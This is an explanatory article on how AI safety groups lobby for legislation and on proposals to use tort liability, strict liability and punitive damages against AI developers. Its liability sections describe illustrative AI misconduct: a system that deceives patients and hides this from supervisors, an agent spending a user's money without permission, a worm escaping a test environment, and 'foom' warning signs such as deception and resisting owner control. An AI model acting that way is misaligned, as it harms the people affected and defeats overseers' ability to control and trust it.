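# How advocacy groups lobby for AI safety legislation, and the use of liability rules as a safety measure

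## Who lobbies for AI safety laws, and what they can ask for

AI safety lobbying is the effort by nonprofit groups to get legislatures to pass laws against severe harm from artificial intelligence. These groups began drafting and promoting bills in earnest in 2023, mostly in the United States, where they lobby both Congress and state legislatures. Their bills mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Drafters usually identify these models by the computing power or money used to train them, or by the developer's revenue. Drafters often also set a threshold for harm, which varies by bill, such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They call the risk of harm above that threshold "catastrophic risk".

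Advocacy groups can ask for remedies ranging from a published safety plan to a ban. Many have also asked for changes to liability rules, which decide who pays after someone gets hurt.

### The groups

The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, was one of three organizations that co-sponsored SB 1047, the California frontier-model bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It describes its purpose as maintaining US leadership in AI and protecting against AI-related threats to national security. It supports policies including a registry of advanced chips, whistleblower protections, and "know-your-customer" reports from providers of advanced models.

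Sneha Revanur created Encode in July 2020, while she was in high school, as a network of unpaid students. She said in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that it now mostly brings together people who already have a stake in AI policy, including social conservatives, actors worried about voice cloning, and mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths. The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, works mainly on guaranteed income, tax credits and monopolies. Its *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State* presents AI as one more market that a few companies could come to control.

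The Secure AI Project drafts and promotes policies to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The Intelligence Horizon's *What SB 53 Actually Does and What Comes Next in AI Policy* introduces the project's co-founder Thomas Woodside as a lead advocate for SB 53, the law that California passed the year after the veto. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* pointed out that the project's head, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder associated with the Democratic donor Dustin Moskovitz. His past job there does not establish who funds the project today. The newspaper also attributed left-wing links to Encode, whose co-executive director replied that the group is nonpartisan and works with both parties.

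Former congressman Brad Carson leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which publishes policy reports and lobbies in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, the oldest of these groups, dates from 2014 and organized the 2023 open letter in favor of a six-month pause in training the largest models. ControlAI, which started in London, asks legislators to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

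### Why a charity keeps a lobbying arm

The Center for AI Safety (2025) is a 501(c)(3), the section of the US tax code for charities, and its Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare organization". Tax law is the reason for having both. Under the rules of the IRS, the federal tax agency, a charity risks its exemption if a substantial part of its activity is trying to influence legislation. This includes contacting legislators or their staff about a bill and urging the public to contact them, but not educational meetings and materials. A charity can therefore publish a report on AI and biological weapons without it counting toward the limit, but asking a senator's aide to support a bill on the subject does count.

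"Substantial" is vague, so most charities are allowed to choose a spending test instead. The sliding scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* starts at 20 percent of a small charity's spending on its mission and is capped at $1 million a year. A charity that spends $10 million on its mission may spend $650,000 on lobbying, and one that spends $17 million or more may spend the full $1 million. A charity that exceeds its limit owes a 25 percent tax on the excess, and if it lobbies too much over a four-year period it may lose its tax exemption.

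A 501(c)(4) has no such limit on lobbying, and IRS guidance lets it lobby as its primary activity. But donors generally cannot deduct their gifts to it, as the IRS explains in *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. So the charity raises deductible money for research and education, and its sister 501(c)(4) does the lobbying. Groups have to set this up early, because a charity that has lost its status through too much lobbying cannot become a 501(c)(4).

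A 501(c)(4) can also keep its donors anonymous. Transformer criticized such groups on both sides of the AI debate for this in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. It argued that the secrecy matters most when a 501(c)(4) gives money to super PACs, campaign funds that must otherwise name their donors.

### How an outside group gets a bill passed

An advocacy group can write a bill but cannot introduce one. Some groups bring a legislator a finished text. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), for example, drafted model legislation before it ran out of funding. Other groups bring only an idea.

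In California, the legislator who carries a bill is called its author, and the group that formally backs it is called its sponsor. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines a sponsor as the legislator, private individual or group who develops a measure and advocates its passage. In Congress, "sponsor" means the legislator whose name is on the bill.

Critics of sponsored bills complain that legislators do not fully understand the bills they carry and that the sponsor is in control. Micheli (2024), in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*, replies that the critics misunderstand the process. The Legislative Counsel, the legislature's own law office, drafts every bill and amendment. The legislator's staff write the talking points, recruit supporters and deal with opponents. This leaves open who chose the bill's substance, and on a subject as technical as frontier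 models, a sponsor with engineers on call has an advantage over a legislator's aide.

From introduction onward the route is public, and the California Legislative Counsel sets it out in *A Guide for Accessing California Legislative Information on the Internet*:

1. The bill normally waits 30 days, then goes to a policy committee and, if it costs money, to a fiscal committee too. Before a hearing, staff write an analysis that typically lists supporters and opponents. It usually names the sponsors as well, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee did in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).
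2. At the hearing the author presents the bill, and people testify for and against it. The committee votes, often after amending the text.
3. The full house votes. An ordinary bill needs 21 of 40 senators or 41 of 80 Assembly members.
4. The other house repeats all of this. If it amends the bill, the first house must agree to the changes or send the bill to a conference committee of six.
5. The governor signs the bill, lets it become law without a signature, or vetoes it. Two thirds of both houses can override a veto.

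The sponsor stays involved at each step. On April 8, 2025, Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action (2025), was in Sacramento to testify for a bill against algorithmic price fixing. The group expected SB 53 to clear its committee the same day on a consent vote, the procedure for uncontested bills. Anyone who lobbies decision makers more than 25 times in two months must register with the state.

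Coalition letters show a legislator how wide the support is. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to the leaders and members of the US Senate about a federal AI law. All the groups described above signed except ControlAI and CAIP, though Economic Security signed through its national arm. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed.

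Most of the bargaining is over amendments. A bill's author may accept one to win votes or quiet an opponent, and another member may push for one that the author opposes. The sponsor cannot vote on either, but it can withdraw its support for the bill.

A federal bill follows a similar path through committees and both houses, then goes to the president instead of a governor. Members of Congress sometimes release a bill's text for comment, as a discussion draft, before formally introducing it. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a federal law usually needs votes from both parties.

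### The instruments

Advocates can choose from seven main tools. These differ in who must act, whether they act before or after harm, and how much an agency or court must understand about AI for the tool to work.

| Instrument | Who acts, and when | What the agency or court must know |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The developer applies before training or release; an agency grants or refuses permission | Whether this model is safe enough, before the public has used it |
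| Binding standards | An agency or legislature writes rules in advance; developers follow them | Which precautions work, and whether the developer took them |
| Disclosure | The developer publishes its safety plan or test results, and reports incidents after they happen | Whether the documents exist and are true |
| Independent audits | An outside auditor examines the developer, before release or at set intervals | Whether the auditor is competent and independent |
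| Whistleblower protection | An employee reports a danger at any time; a court steps in if the employer retaliates | What the employee had reason to believe, and why the employer punished them |
| Liability | An injured person or a public prosecutor sues, usually after harm | Who caused the harm and, under some rules, what a careful developer would have done |
| Halt to development | A government forbids certain training before it starts | Who has the computing power to break the ban, and what would justify lifting it |

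Licensing requires the most expertise from an agency. A drug regulator can wait for clinical trials, but there is no agreed equivalent for general-purpose AI models. Disclosure requires the least, which is also its weakness, since a company can publish a poor plan, follow it and break no law. Revanur made a similar concession to Qureshi, saying that many companies were already writing safety plans voluntarily before California and New York required them, and that the real gain was having states that can regulate quickly if Congress does not. A group may therefore value a bill for reasons that are not in its text.

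The tools also depend on one another. An auditor with no legal standard to apply can only check a company against its own promises. A whistleblower can tell an understaffed agency where to look, but that helps only if the law gives the agency something to enforce. Drafters therefore tend to combine the tools, and the first version of SB 1047 had nearly all of them in some form. The September 2026 letter, which did not mention liability, called for both binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, on the ground that transparency is not enough without binding rules.

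Advocates favor liability rules partly because they leave the hard questions until there are facts to examine. The drawback is that by then somebody has already been harmed.

### The legal terms

Under tort law, a person who suffers harm can sue whoever caused it. Much of tort law rests on a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent some kind of harm. For example, drivers must pay reasonable attention to other road users. *Negligence* is liability for failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is negligent, but one who was driving carefully when the cyclist swerved is not. This rule is in California's Civil Code, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited as the existing law that SB 1047 would add to.

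Under *strict liability*, a person can be liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. For example, a Californian whose dog bites a passer-by in the street pays for the injury even if the dog had never bitten anyone and the owner held the leash tightly.

*Product liability* holds the manufacturer or seller legally responsible for harm caused by a defect in a product, such as a bad design or a missing warning. A typical case is a ladder with a rung that snaps under normal weight. It is uncertain whether this rule applies to AI, because American courts have typically classed software as a service rather than a product, as Haykel (2025) notes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for ARI.

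Courts award *punitive damages* on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to punish or deter. A jury might award them against a carmaker whose managers knew that a fuel tank tended to rupture and sold the car anyway.

One of Haykel's cases shows how much the choice between negligence and strict liability can matter. In February 2025 OpenAI's experimental agent Operator, a program that acts on websites for its user, spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission. OpenAI had built in safeguards against this kind of purchase. If the reporter had sued for negligence, the dispute would have been over whether those safeguards were reasonable given what OpenAI knew. Under a strict liability rule that covered such losses, he would only have had to show that Operator spent the money.

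A *safe harbor* protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. For example, a video site that promptly removes pirated films when the owner complains can avoid paying damages for its users' copying. In Haykel's terms, the carrot is a safe harbor that gives companies immunity in return for audits and disclosure, the stick is tort liability, and the "net" is a compensation scheme that pays victims regardless of who was at fault.

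*Preemption* occurs when federal law overrides state law. Some federal laws set a floor, which states may exceed, while others bar states from setting different rules. Many states have a minimum wage above the federal one, but a state may not require a different nutrition label on packaged food, even if it thinks its own is better. A federal AI law could take either approach to the state laws that these groups have helped to pass, and the September 2026 letter asked for a floor.

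### Framing

Framing a proposal means choosing which danger, comparison or value to emphasize when presenting it, without changing its text. When SB 1047 passed the California Senate in May 2024, Economic Security California Action (2024) led with CalCompute, the public computing cluster the bill would create, and with technology that serves the public as well as private profit. Seven weeks earlier, the Judiciary Committee's summary had opened with safeguards against critical harms and mentioned the cluster last. Both descriptions were accurate, but someone who read only the first could have thought the bill was about access to computers.

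One group may also frame its work differently for different audiences. The CAIS Action Fund introduces itself with American leadership and national security, then asks donors on the same page to help reduce "global-scale risk from artificial intelligence". These descriptions don't show what a bill it supports would require of a developer, which depends on the bill's thresholds, duties and penalties, and on who enforces them. Adding a provision to win an ally, or dropping one to quiet an opponent, goes beyond framing because it changes the law itself.

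## 2023 to early 2024: from public warnings to draft bills

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter dated March 22, 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

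A paragraph near the end of the open letter proposed measures for policymakers, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) expanded that list into seven recommendations. An accredited outside auditor would have to certify a high-risk system before release. A company would have to complete a risk assessment before it could use large amounts of computing power, and chips would carry firmware that could alert regulators to an unauthorized training run. Developers of general-purpose AI would be strictly liable for the harm their systems caused. The institute focused on computing power because regulators can measure it more easily than talent, data or algorithms, and because the supply chain for advanced chips involves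 few companies.

The second letter, published by the Center for AI Safety on May 30, was a single sentence and proposed no policy. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* said the purpose was to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. A forum post announcing the letter, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, expressed hope that it would move extinction risk into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without embarrassment.

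The signatures were the useful part for lobbyists. In 2022, an advocate who raised extinction with a senator's aide could expect to be asked who else believed it, and advocates could now point to the signatories. But the same names also invited suspicion. In the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times also asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

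No lab paused. On the day of the second letter, the Future of Life Institute complained in *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) that work on advanced AI had, if anything, sped up. When the six months ran out in September, the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) collected signers' views on what should happen next. By then two senators had a written plan.

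### Licensing in the Senate

The plan grew out of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he favored a new agency to license the most capable models. Other speakers also supported licensing. The following month, the director of CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new body to license AI software.

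In September, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, released a framework, an outline of a law rather than a bill. The one-page text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal has five parts, the first of which is licensing. Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. Licensed developers would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share the power to enforce the rules.

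The second part, on liability, would let people harmed by an AI system sue the company directly. Congress would also make clear that Section 230, which shields websites from suits over what their users post, does not cover AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *Oversight of AI* that this could bring a spate of lawsuits. The remaining parts dealt with export controls, transparency, and protections for consumers and children.

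The framework attracted support from both industry and safety groups. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it "a strong and positive step", and the Center for AI Policy quoted him near the top of its own endorsement, *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). The next day, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wrote to eight members of Congress in support of a similar regime, in a letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023). Under their version, a developer would have had to show that an advanced system was ethical, fair, safe and reliable, and that its benefits outweighed its risks, before releasing it. The letter covered bias and labor displacement as well as loss of control, and the two groups rejected the idea that Congress had to choose between addressing present and future harms.

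The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wanted the liability part to go further. It asked for an explicit duty of care and for joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect full damages from any one responsible party. If a criminal with no money used a model to cause a disaster, the victims could then recover from the developer. CAIP also wanted strict liability when physical harm or property damage exceeded $100 million. It argued that a negligence case depends on whether the defendant followed accepted practice, and that any detailed statement of accepted practice in AI would be out of date within a few years.

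Congress never enacted the framework. CAIP, meanwhile, had started to write the statute itself.

### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) put a version of its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act online in March 2024. In *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), CAIP described it as matching one part of an action plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI. CAIP formally launched the act on April 9. In *Release* (2024), CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that private companies lack the incentives to deal with the risk fully, and that leading developers had admitted this.

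The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. The agency would have sorted AI systems into four tiers, at first partly by the computation used in the final training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*.

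| Tier | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Under 10²⁴ FLOP at first | Nothing |
| Medium concern | 10²⁴ FLOP or more, and not in a higher tier | Register the training plan, test monthly, and stop and report if the system scores 80 percent on any listed benchmark |
| High concern | A capability that could pose major security risks, or close to the frontier | Get permits |
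| Extremely high concern | The agency would write the definition within 12 months | Meet deployment rules due within 30 months |

A high-concern system would need separate permits for the hardware, for training, for holding the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for deployment. A substantial change would require a new application. A panel of three randomly chosen judges, employed by the agency and helped by technical evaluators, would decide within 60 days. The panel would score each application on criteria such as the plan for detecting incidents, the evidence that the system was "robustly aligned", and the means of shutting it down. Applicants could appeal, eventually to the courts. The agency could also require insurance. For the top tier, the criteria included mathematical proof of alignment and an inherent inability to help with weapons of mass destruction.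 Since nobody knows how to meet either criterion for a powerful model, Mowshowitz read this tier as a ban for now.

The liability clauses went beyond what CAIP had asked of the senators six months earlier. Developers would owe a duty of care, and victims and public authorities could sue. Liability would be strict except for bona fide errors, and courts could add punitive damages. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its model was open source or that it had not foreseen the model's misbehavior. Mowshowitz supports liability in principle, but he thought the bill set it about as high as anyone could sanely propose.

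The draft bill also included criminal penalties. Training a system after the agency had refused a permit would have been a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, while training one without ever applying would have been only a misdemeanor, punishable by six months to a year. Mowshowitz pointed out that this would have given developers a reason not to apply.

The emergency powers drew the most alarm. In an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or order a general moratorium. Published accounts differ on who could declare an emergency. Mowshowitz writes that the president could declare one for up to a year, and that anything longer would need Congress. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), a hostile opinion piece, says the agency could declare one alone. Green-Lowe, in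 *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, writes that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval, which suggests that the agency could act first and then need the president to confirm its decision. Even on that reading, an appointed official could have halted a company's work for two months.

Green-Lowe was answering Neil Chilson's article in Reason, *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, which had attacked the bill. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and some of its donors and members consider AI one of the gravest risks.) Two of Green-Lowe's other replies are weaker than they look. He said the bill exempted harmless systems such as weather models, but Mowshowitz read the exemption as a fast-track application of under two pages, which some developers would still have had to file. He also said that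 open-source projects would pay no fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but the deployment criteria were a bigger obstacle than fees. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot monitor the model, shut it down or stop others from modifying it, so it would fail most of the criteria however fairly the agency applied them.

Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the permits an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that the government would approve speech in advance. Mowshowitz endorsed most of the bill's core ideas but wanted a higher compute threshold and firmer rules in place of scores. He also reported that someone with government experience thought an existing agency would be better placed to do the work.

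No member of Congress had agreed to sponsor the draft when it came out, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in the forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had not counted on Congress passing the whole draft, and in *Model Legislation* (2024) it invited congressional offices to use all or part of the text. In April 2025, CAIP published a successor, the Responsible AI Act, built around testing requirements for advanced systems.

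The Center for AI Policy ran out of money before either text made progress. In a public appeal, Green-Lowe wrote that traditional donors would not keep the group going and that it would close in 30 days without new funds. The group's *AI Policy Weekly #77* then announced the closure, after two years of work. One of the staff's last projects was an estimate of what the model legislation would cost to carry out. A post-mortem on the Effective Altruism Forum, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, blamed the failure partly on hiring mistakes and partly on funders who favored research over advocacy.

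### Foundation-funded staff

In October 2023, while these groups were pressing Congress, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. The concern was that a donor worried about catastrophic risk was helping to choose the people who advised legislators on it.

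The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a fellowship program that places scientists in Congress since the 1970s, and congressional offices with few technical staff usually welcome the help. It was new for one donor with a strong view on AI risk to support both the fellows and many of the groups working on it.

Some people in the field thought the effect was real. In the article *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Washington researcher on AI and biosecurity, who spoke anonymously for fear of losing funding, said that constant repetition was pushing policymakers toward a focus on existential risk. The researcher complained that Washington had neglected the work on whether the risk existed at all. This is one person's account of opinion in Washington, and it does not show that a fellow changed the text of any bill. The most ambitious bill of the period is also a poor example of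 donor power. The Federalist described CAIP as linked to Open Philanthropy, but any such link did not keep CAIP open.

### The charge of protecting large companies

The most damaging objection to licensing was that it would benefit the companies it was supposed to control. This is called regulatory capture, where an industry comes to influence its own regulator, often to keep out competitors. A firm with hundreds of lawyers can complete a permit application more easily than a startup.

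Critics who thought licensing would protect established AI companies could point first to those companies' support for it. Altman had himself proposed licensing to the Senate, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had praised the framework. This suggests self-interest, but a company that sincerely thought its product was dangerous would have done the same. The text of CAIP's bill is better evidence, because its effect does not depend on anyone's motives. The bill would have scored applicants on factors including their resources, their reputation and their "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities", all of which favor firms that have already built large models. Mowshowitz, a sympathetic reader of the bill, worried that an agency with this much discretion could lock out newcomers, or refuse Elon Musk a permit because an administration disliked him.

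The drafters had anticipated this problem. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. CAIP's bill barred senior officials from owning AI stocks or having worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and from lobbying for three years after they left. It also did not regulate small models, and it provided for fee exemptions and support for small businesses. Supporters could also cite the Future of Life Institute's April 2023 paper, which had argued that only the best-resourced companies could afford to train the most powerful models, so there were few small competitors at the frontier to shut out. That argument holds for frontier developers but is weaker for companies that build on openly released models, because they might have lost access to those models.

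A different objection came from the left. In The Verge's *The Senate's Hearing on AI Regulation Was Dangerously Friendly*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, predicted that licensing would become a "superficial checkbox exercise". Companies would say they were licensed and carry on as before, without facing "any real liability when these systems go wrong".

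The pause letter, the framework and the model bill had all included liability, usually below licensing. The charge of regulatory capture gave advocates a reason to prioritize it more. A company cannot use a liability rule to deny a rival permission to operate, and companies rarely seek more exposure to lawsuits, so a group that proposed such a rule was harder to portray as serving OpenAI's interests. A liability rule also did not require a new agency, which Congress showed little sign of creating. In May 2024 the Senate's AI working group published a roadmap of recommendations instead of a licensing bill. *Vision Into Action* (2024), the Future of Life Institute's response a month later, placed its chapter on liability directly after the one on testing advanced models.

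## 2024: the case for using liability to make AI safer

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who had worked mainly on climate policy, made the fullest argument for putting liability first. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposed changing the rules on who pays for AI accidents so that developers would have to account for disasters too large for any court to compensate. Weil told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that the idea helps answer the charge that AI safety proposals serve big tech companies.

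### What existing law leaves out

Weil starts from the idea of a negative externality, a harm to someone outside a transaction. If a company sells access to a model and a customer's use of it injures a stranger, the price of access doesn't account for that injury. The problem gets worse as the possible harm grows. Weil gave Filan the example of a company with an even chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. That is a bad bet for everyone else, but the company's owners might take it because they would lose only their own lives and money.

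Governments often tax externalities, and Weil used to advocate a carbon tax, but he thinks AI should be governed mainly through liability. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular ton. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argued that regulators cannot easily measure how much risk a given AI model adds, but that people hurt by a model can often find out which one it was and who built it. A tax on large models would also cost a careful developer as much as a careless one.

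At present, the victim would usually have to prove negligence. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compared this with suing a driver who has hit a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was necessary or whether he needed such a heavy car. Similarly, someone suing an AI developer has to point to a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make these systems reliably safe. Before GPT-5 was released, Weil predicted that OpenAI would probably not be liable if it ran all the standard tests on the model and a criminal later got around the safeguards to run a huge scam, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were weak. He told Filan that product liability would add little, because a plaintiff claiming a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design would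 have prevented the injury.

Other lawyers think negligence covers more cases. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) considered a case plausible under existing law in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. In another, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. Courts have since begun to hear real cases. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, which a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss in 2025 and which later settled. He expects plaintiffs in such cases to find enough evidence of carelessness, because the chatbots' alleged behavior was so egregious. Such cases are weak evidence of how negligence would apply to a well-tested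 model that fails in a new way, which is the situation Weil worries about.

Even a perfect negligence rule could not make companies pay for the largest harms. Nobody can sue after human extinction, or after a disaster that shuts down the courts. A smaller catastrophe, such as one that kills a million people, would bankrupt the company long before it had paid everyone. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay what it owes "judgment-proof". A company worth $20 billion loses the same $20 billion whether its model does $30 billion of damage or $3 trillion, so it has no more financial reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one. Insurance raises the amount a company can pay, but Weil told Filan that policies tend to top out around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths at the value US agencies put on a life.

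Anthropic had written to California legislators about SB 1047 in favor of holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Its chief executive had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Weil replied to Anthropic that a penalty payable only after a catastrophe could not deter companies from risking extinction.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Weil would make developers strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when people take care, such as keeping a tiger or blasting with dynamite. Weil argues that training and releasing powerful AI systems with unpredictable abilities belongs in the same category.

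A judge deciding whether an activity qualifies considers the size of the risk, how far reasonable care reduces it, how common the activity is, and its value to society. Van der Merwe and his co-authors thought frontier AI could conceivably meet the test, since only a few companies develop it and the risks might be very large. But they noted that courts rarely add to the list of qualifying activities, and usually refuse to apply the rule to a dangerous object after its maker has sold it. Weil considers applying the rule to frontier AI a modest extension of existing law, but he does not expect judges to do so unless someone persuades them that the danger is real. A state legislature could make the change by statute.

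Strict liability would also encourage safety research that negligence law does not. A company that has taken every established precaution has met its duty of care, so negligence law gives it little reason to invent a new one. Under strict liability, the company would still pay for any remaining accidents, so it would gain from finding ways to prevent them.

Ramakrishnan's main objection concerns misuse. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. Under a completely general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to compensate the victim because its model taught the novice to code. He thinks almost every court would reject that result. He also points out that foundation models (the general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT) produce benefits their developers cannot charge for. A developer that had to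 pay for all the harm but collected only part of the benefit might withdraw features that do more good than harm.

Weil answers that if AI produces such benefits, governments should subsidize them directly rather than let developers leave injured people uncompensated. His rule is also narrower than the one in Ramakrishnan's example. It covers foreseeable harm from the activity's inherent dangers, and a court could decide that giving programming lessons is not what makes AI dangerous. The court would have more trouble drawing that line for a model that helps an experienced hacker find a flaw in a bank's software, since the same ability helps the bank repair it.

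### Punitive damages for catastrophes that did not happen

Strict liability does not help with harms too large to pay for, so Weil would make developers pay for the risk of such harms before they happen. If a system causes a harm small enough to be compensated, and the way it failed suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay punitive damages for the larger risk.

His usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a dangerous drug. When it can't recruit enough patients honestly, it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The patients fall ill and sue. In his August 2024 version, 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that using the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Multiplying the probability by the cost gives an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided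 among the patients, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

The reasoning extends an older theory by the law-and-economics scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell. As Filan summarized it in the interview, punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer is never caught. If only one victim in ten sues, a company that has caused ten injuries pays for one, so the court should multiply the payment by ten. Weil applied the theory to catastrophes, for which the chance of a successful lawsuit is close to zero. He admitted that courts had not adopted the theory even from Polinsky and Shavell, who were far more prestigious than he was.

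The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed something similar for AI in a blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control before they notice anything wrong. Hanson reasoned that for every such disaster there would be many near misses, for example an AI that tried to hide its plans and failed. He wanted strict liability, compulsory insurance and extra damages according to the formula

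D = (M + H) × F^N

D is what the owner pays and H is the harm to the victims. N is the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm, from a list of eight that includes self-improvement, deception and fighting the owner for control. Legislators would set M and F. If F were 2 and all eight signs were present, the owner would pay at least 256 times the harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, said he could see the plan helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

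Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil thought Hanson's formula was arbitrary because it gives all eight signs equal weight and many of them are matters of degree. He preferred to have juries estimate the expected harm directly. But he told Filan that a legislature could write a formula into law if someone found one that tracked the risk well and was easier to apply.

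### A worked example

To see how large the awards could become, suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, after which nobody could collect anything. It also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a related accident with $50 million in damage.

The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 trillion divided by 10,000, or $1 billion. The developer should weigh this cost against its profits before releasing the system. But a court can charge the developer only if the accident happens, and the chance of that is 1 in 100. For the developer to pay $1 billion on average, the punitive damages after an accident must be 100 times as large, or $100 billion. That is 2,000 times the $50 million in compensation.

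Weil's own formula gives the same result. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he calculated a plaintiff's share of the punitive damages, S, as

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

Here N is the expected harm that no court could compensate, which is $1 billion in the example. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, $50 million. CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct, which is 1 percent of $50 million, or $500,000. CP divided by CT is 100, and the last fraction, which adjusts for the type of accident, equals 1 when only one type is possible.

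However, Weil then suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has done by the time the company withdraws it. In the example, that would make CT $50 million and reduce the award to $1 billion. His clinical trial example has the same weakness, because it charges the $2 billion once, as though the accident had been certain. A developer that expects such an accident only 1 time in 100 will expect to pay only 1 percent of what the catastrophic risk costs everyone else.

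The table compares what the developer in the invented example would pay under different rules, assuming that it pays nothing after a catastrophe.

| Rule | Payment after the accident | Average cost when deciding on release | Share of expected harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $50 million | $0.5 million | 0.05% |
| Punitive damages of nine times compensation | $500 million | $5 million | 0.5% |
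| Expected catastrophe charged once | $1.05 billion | $10.5 million | 1% |
| Full award, but the developer can pay only $10 billion | $10 billion | $100 million | 10% |
| Full award, paid in full | $100.05 billion | $1 billion | 100% |

American courts would be very unlikely to approve the full award. The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court wrote that few awards much above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable. The ratio in the invented example is more than 200 times that. The amount, $100 billion, would also be extraordinary. Galasso and Luo cite a count of one hundred American cases through 2008 with punitive awards of at least $100 million, which is a thousandth of that amount.

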